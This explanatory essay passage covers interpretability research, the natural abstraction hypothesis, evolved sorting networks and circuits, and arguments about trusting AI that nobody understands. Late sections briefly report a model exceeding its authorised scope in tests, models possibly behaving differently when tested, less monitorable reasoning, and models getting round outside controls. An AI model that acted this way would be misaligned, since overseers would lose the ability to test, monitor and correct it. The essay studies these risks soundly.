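*Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the circuits did not always show what the models were doing.

Drori tried a nonsense task in which the right word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's name. The model had never learned this task, yet removing parts of the model left a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% right. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about ten nodes. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people. The full model was right 81% of the time when both were the same sex. Drori had extracted the circuits using only opposite-sex pairs, and many of them got nearly every same-sex pair wrong. These circuits used a shortcut,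 such as choosing the opposite of the second person's sex, that the full model could not have been relying on.

Drori blames the method of removing parts, and doesn't conclude that sparse training fails. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the problem by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. A rule counted only if it also worked on new text. For example, one weight mattered only at the words "import" and "from". By their strictest test, rules held for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the calculation.

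In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) restricted neurons' activity instead of their connections. Each layer of their small model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time. To test how readable the neurons were, they had a language model describe what activates each one, then use the description to guess which new texts would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 61% for those of a dense model that predicted the stories equally well, where chance would give 50%. The dense model needed only an eighth as many neurons per layer. When the researchers trained dense layers to imitate the sparse ones, each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse neurons.

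That last experiment is evidence against 1a3orn's third claim, at least for small models. The two versions do nearly the same job, but one is much easier to read, so a good part of the difficulty comes from structure. The claim may still hold for large models. A readable model of everything people write about would have an enormous number of readable parts, and nobody has trained one that performs nearly as well as the best models.

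The company Guide Labs claims to have gone furthest in that direction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion weights. Just before its output, the model must express its internal state as a sum of more than 33,000 named concepts and a remainder for whatever they don't cover. Anyone can then calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a word, and turn a concept up or down. By the company's own figures, the model scores within about 10% of similar models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation, and the penalty for readability does not grow with size. But an ordinary large network still works out which concepts apply, so someone can see that the concept "contract law" led to a word without learning how the model recognised contract law.

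### Do machines find the concepts that people use?

Labelling the parts of a learned system would be much easier if the system used the same concepts as people. Wentworth, though sceptical about labels, is the best-known advocate of the idea that it would. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, most minds that learn about the same world will arrive at mostly the same high-level concepts, because the world allows only certain useful summaries. The exact motion of the molecules in a tank of gas soon becomes useless for predicting anything outside the tank, but the gas's temperature and pressure remain useful. Any learner that has to predict what the gas will do therefore has a reason to track them.

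Some evidence supports this. Cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and networks trained on photographs develop similar detectors. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board, and found that its activity encoded what was on each square. They labelled the pieces black or white, and needed a fairly complicated decoder to recover them. Neel Nanda then found that a much simpler decoder works if the pieces are labelled "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is. People easily understand that distinction, but the first researchers hadn't tried it.

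Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks also become more alike as they improve. They checked whether pictures that a vision model treats as similar have captions that a language model treats as similar. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as a strong match. Two networks could also match each other and still differ from people. A language model that shares people's concepts may do so because people wrote its training data. The larger Guide Labs models matched human concepts better than the smaller ones, but the company had trained all of them to match those concepts.

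The clearest evidence against full convergence comes from a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. They made changes to photographs that people could hardly see but that caused a trained network to put each one in a wrong, randomly chosen category. They then labelled each photograph with that category. To a person, the photographs looked mislabelled, with frogs called ships and horses called cars. But a new network trained only on these photographs classified about 63% of ordinary ones correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten categories. The faint patterns that changed the first network's answers must carry real information about what ordinary photographs show. People don't use these patterns and have no names for them, so an explanation in terms of ears and wheels would leave out part of what the network relies on.

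## Systems that work without being understood

Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on photographs that appeared to be mislabelled, and it still recognised most ordinary photographs. Nobody had to know which patterns it used. People can build a working machine without understanding it, which Dyson calls the loophole in his third law. In 1950, Alan Turing described a way to build such a machine.

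Turing (1950) estimated how long programming a mind by hand would take. He doubted that a machine would need more than a billion binary digits to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people might finish in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it.

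Turing hoped that a child's mind is like a new notebook, with little built in and plenty of blank pages, so that the starting program would be easy to write. An experimenter would teach a machine running this program, see how well it learned, change the program and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, partly because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to correct it. The search could continue without that understanding, but more slowly.

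Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. He expected this to be most true late in the education of a machine that had started from a well-tried program. Today's language models fit this description, since people know the learning procedure well but have a poor understanding of what the models have learned. Turing also accepted that learned behaviour is never completely certain to give the right result, because if it were, the machine could not unlearn it.

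### Competence without comprehension

A search can work without explanations because none of its steps uses one. To improve the table for the counter game, a program could change entries at random, play a thousand games with each version, and keep the version that won most often. If one version won 612 games and another won 580, the program would keep the first. Adding the explanation that the first version leaves multiples of four more often wouldn't change that choice. Gradient descent doesn't use the reason for an improvement either.

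The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this into a general principle, which he called "competence without comprehension". In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009), he recounts a critic's complaint from 1868 that Darwin's theory would allow someone to make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thought the critic had described the theory correctly but was wrong to object to it. He saw the same idea in Turing's early work on computing. Until then, computers were people, who had to understand some mathematics to do their jobs. Turing broke the work into steps so simple that a machine could carry them out without knowing what a number is. In a talk for Big Think, Dennett says that comprehension is an effect of having many competences. People usually treat it as the source of competence, he says, as when they send their children to university.

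In Dennett's two examples, a calculator doesn't understand arithmetic but the engineers who designed it do, whereas nobody understood the eye when evolution produced it. His phrase "competence without comprehension" refers to what the system or process comprehends, so it covers designed systems as well as learned ones. The eye shows that competence can arise without anyone understanding it, but not that every kind of competence can, or that people can safely depend on competence that arises this way.

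### Sorting programs that nobody wrote

The computer designer Danny Hillis produced an early artificial example. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved sorting networks, which are fixed lists of steps for putting numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Four numbers need five steps:

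1. Compare the first position with the second.
2. Compare the third with the fourth.
3. Compare the first with the third. The smallest number is now in first place.
4. Compare the second with the fourth. The largest is now in last place.
5. Compare the second with the third, the only two that can still be in the wrong order.

The best method known in 1962 for 16 numbers took 65 steps, and its inventors conjectured that no method could take fewer. Others reduced this to 63, then 62, and in 1969 to 60.

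Hillis started with 65,536 networks and scored each by how many sample lists it sorted correctly. His program discarded the worse half, combined pairs of the remaining networks, made a few random changes, and repeated this for up to 5,000 generations. The best network took 65 steps to sort a list. The population tended to settle on fairly good networks that no small change could improve, and most of the sample lists were too easy to tell good networks from better ones. So Hillis evolved the lists too, and scored them by how often the networks failed to sort them. He said in a later interview that the lists evolved to expose whatever was wrong with a network, which kept the networks from getting stuck. The best network then took 61 steps, one more than the best human design.

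In another interview, recorded in 2016 and published by Web of Stories as *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, Hillis said he could see every line of his evolved sorting programs but couldn't explain why they worked. He suspected that some things have no explanation simple enough for a person to follow.

The sorting networks are only modest evidence for this, because people supplied about half of each one. Hillis started them all with 32 steps that most of the best known designs share, and those steps are easy to explain. With the positions numbered 0 to 15 in binary, each of four rounds compares the pairs that differ only in one digit, using a different digit each round. Steps 1 to 4 of the method for four numbers do the same in two rounds. If the best network kept all 32 steps, evolution supplied only the other 29, and one person's failure to explain those doesn't show that nobody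 could.

People can be certain that such a network works even if nobody can explain it. Hillis notes that a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort every list of numbers. Suppose a network leaves a 9 ahead of a 5. If every number from 9 upwards becomes a 1 and every smaller number becomes a 0, the network makes equivalent swaps and leaves a 1 ahead of a 0. So any network that fails on some list of numbers also fails on a list of zeros and ones. For 16 positions there are only 65,536 such lists, and a computer can try them all in well under a second. People therefore lose very little by not understanding the network, because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is and a short set of tests covers every case.

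### A circuit that depended on its chip

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), the engineer Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a chip whose cells a computer can reconnect by loading new settings. He used 100 cells in one corner, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to tell a 1,000-hertz tone from a 10,000-hertz one, holding its output at five volts for one and zero for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the waves, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. This made the task hard, because each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second while one wave of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, and many people thought it was impossible.

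Thompson began with 50 random configurations. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored the configuration by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best configuration passed unchanged into the next generation, and the computer made the other 49 by combining high scorers and altering two or three bits in each. In earlier experiments, he had checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and evolution made no progress because small improvements did not raise the score. He also had to adjust the score so that a circuit that merely copied its input got no credit.

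The best of the original 50 circuits put out five volts whatever its input was. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input, and after about 4,100, Thompson could find no fault with it. The run took two to three weeks, during which he worked on something else.

Thompson then tested which of the 100 cells the circuit needed by fixing their outputs at constant values. He could fix 68 of them at once without any effect, so the circuit depended only on the other 32. But some of those 32 had no path of connections to the circuit's output, so on a circuit diagram they couldn't have mattered. Fixing one of these cells badly disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used its output. Thompson suggested that these cells were affecting their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers had meant the cells to work as logic gates,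 but evolution kept anything that improved the score, including physical effects that designers try to exclude.

The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. During evolution, the chip's temperature stayed within about five degrees of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. It began to make errors at 43°C, when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb next to the chip, and at 23.5°C, when he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the best configuration into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another configuration from the final population of 50 was almost perfect there, and a hundred more generations removed the remaining errors.

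Designers avoid such problems by dividing a system into parts they can understand one at a time and restricting how the parts interact. Thompson points out that these restrictions waste much of what the silicon can do. In return, a digital design depends only on properties that every chip of its type is supposed to have, so it works on millions of chips. His evolved circuit depended on whatever had stayed the same during its trials. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages. This might make them more robust, but whoever sets up the trials has to think of every condition that could change.

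Thompson and a colleague later found that the circuit was completely inactive while its input was high. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the input dropped, the output correctly reflected how long the input had been high. They ruled out hidden pulses and heat, and guessed that a small electric charge was building up or draining away somewhere on the chip, but couldn't confirm it. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips worked. The apparently unconnected cells lay beside paths where timing was critical, and holding them constant probably altered the delays slightly.

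Even this partial explanation was useful. An unusual circuit can run normally for a long time and then suddenly behave differently, and half-second tests would never reveal this. But this whole circuit returns to the same logical state each time the input goes high, so the two researchers could conclude that such a change was very unlikely.

### Trusting a track record

People rely on many medicines without understanding how they work. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane discovered in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. Lithium has treated bipolar disorder for even longer, and researchers still disagree about how it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London argued that doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why, and that it is inconsistent to demand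 more of AI, which should instead be judged by careful testing.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the two groups are alike on average in every other way, including ways nobody has thought of. This is why the trial can establish that the drug works. A randomised trial would also have exposed the problem with the pneumonia model that Lipton described, which rated patients with asthma as low-risk, but it would have done so through extra deaths among those patients. Someone who looked at what the model had learned could see the problem beforehand.

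Trials are also poor at ruling out rare failures. If a failure has probability p in each case and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. So if 3,000 patients take a drug without a serious reaction, doctors can be fairly confident that fewer than one patient in a thousand will have one. But an AI system may handle far more cases. If it passed a million tests without a disaster and then answered a billion questions a day, the same calculation would allow for up to about 3,000 disasters a day.

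The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend reliance on systems that nobody can follow in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They were writing about computer simulations, which do too many calculations for any person to check. Their position, computational reliabilism, is that people are justified in believing a simulation's results if it is a reliable process, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. They name four kinds of evidence for this:

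- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which examines whether the results survive changes to the model's assumptions.
- The record of similar simulations, including the failures.
- The judgement of experts.

None of these requires anyone to follow every step. But a weather simulation starts from equations of physics that people understand, and experts can tell when a result is physically absurd. A language model has no such equations for its programmers to verify, so trust in it has to rest more on its record. Durán and Karin Jongsma applied computational reliabilism to medical AI in 2021. The approach suits a program that reads one kind of scan, because doctors can later find out which patients were ill and check the program's results. It is harder to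 apply to a system that people use for almost anything, since a good record on one task may be little evidence of how the system will do on the next.

### Whether the next case is like the last

Any argument from a track record assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Thalidomide shows what can happen when they don't. Its makers sold it from 1957 as an unusually safe sedative without having tested it properly in pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Someone could have prevented this without knowing how the drug worked, but only by realising that pregnant women were a different case.

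A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, which is too many to list. Some users also search deliberately for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, much as Hillis's lists evolved to defeat his networks. Developers can use Hillis's method and search for failures before they release a model. But they can't then check every case, as Hillis could with his 65,536 lists.

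Unlike a medicine, a model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, but training could produce something similar without anyone intending it. The unspoken words that Gurnee and colleagues found during some safety tests suggest that this already happens. Good results on such tests are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use than they appear, and researchers discovered the problem by looking inside the model.

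The record in 2026 gives some support to both sides. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters (September 2026) said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in the company's tests. The tests caught this before release, which didn't require knowing the cause. But the result also shows that developers can't assume a new model will stay within its limits until they have tested it. Training changes the weights with each version, so a good record for one version is only indirect evidence about the next. And if developers retrained the model until it passed, they would still need to know whether it had stopped exceeding its authority in general or only in situations like the tests.

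One way to check what a model is doing is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI reported in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that this reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that it is harder to tell from the text what the model is doing. Written reasoning was never a complete account, but checking it takes little effort, works on ordinary tasks as well as tests, and can show that a model is exceeding its authority before any harm occurs. If the reasoning becomes less informative, people have to rely more on the model's track record while giving models tasks that the record doesn't cover.

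### How much understanding to demand

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people's understanding of their machines should keep pace with the machines' performance. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play draughts better than he did. Wiener allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they make, but this could take years, and a fast machine could finish its task long before then. Criticism would be useless if it came after the damage. He also warned that a machine may achieve exactly the goal people give it, even if that goal is not what they want. He compared this to the story of a magic monkey's paw, in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

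Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own, and that its conclusions follow from the program and data that people give it. This is true, but it doesn't answer Wiener, since people may not know what follows from them until the machine runs. Turing had made much the same point in 1950, writing that most programs people could give a machine would make it do something they couldn't make sense of.

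Wiener's argument depends on speed and on whether people can undo the result. Understanding a program a year late does no harm if it recommends books, but even a minute's delay may be too long if it controls weapons or a power grid. His argument requires only that people know enough to notice that something is going wrong and stop it in time, which may be much less than they would need to rebuild the machine.

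The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people should design AI to be safe from the start rather than try to make it safe afterwards. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the machine asks first, and the user correctly stops the plan when it is bad, the expected value rises to 6.

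This reasoning holds whatever else the machine has learned, so people can rely on it without examining what the machine knows. But if the user misjudges 40% of plans, asking is worth 3.6 − 1.6 = 2, no more than acting at once, and if the machine is certain that it knows what the user wants, it gains nothing by asking. The reasoning also applies only if the machine makes its decisions this way, and nobody knows how to establish that for a language model.

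Russell also helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes a checker that accepts a learned system's plans only with a proof. He has called for rules that would forbid certain behaviour, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers, and would require developers to show in advance that their systems won't do it. He compares this to nuclear power, where a builder must make the case that a plant is safe before it runs. In his view, developers shouldn't be exempt just because they don't understand their systems well enough to do the same. The standard would be hard to meet, since machine-checked proofs so far cover only small, carefully written programs. Applying it strictly would probably keep today's most capable models off the market.

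Others think that people can make AI safe as they have made other technologies safe, by using it and correcting its faults. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the beginnings of a theory of heat engines until 1824. Boilers exploded and killed many people, and engineers gradually learned to build better ones. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compares AI to jet engines, which became extremely reliable through decades of refinement. OpenAI has long argued for releasing its models in stages, so that society and the company can learn from each one while the stakes are still fairly low.

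The most careful version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, because organisations take years to change how they work, and they expect this to leave time to correct mistakes. They also point out that people control many systems from outside. An operator can restrict a program's permissions, monitor its actions, require approval for important steps, and shut it down if it passes some limit. The operator can do this without being able to explain the program, just as a bank can require two signatures on a large payment without knowing how its employees think.

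Outside controls are more dependable than a track record because they don't depend on the model resembling its earlier versions. But people have to know what to forbid and notice when a model gets round a limit, and both become harder as the model becomes more capable. Gradual deployment has a similar weakness. It works when early failures are small, visible and correctable, as they were for an engine at a single mine. Wiener and Russell worry about a system whose first serious failure is none of these. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are unlikely to give such a system so much power before they have experience with it. All of them accept that people can rely on what they don't understand in some cases, so they disagree mainly about how much harm the first serious failure could do.
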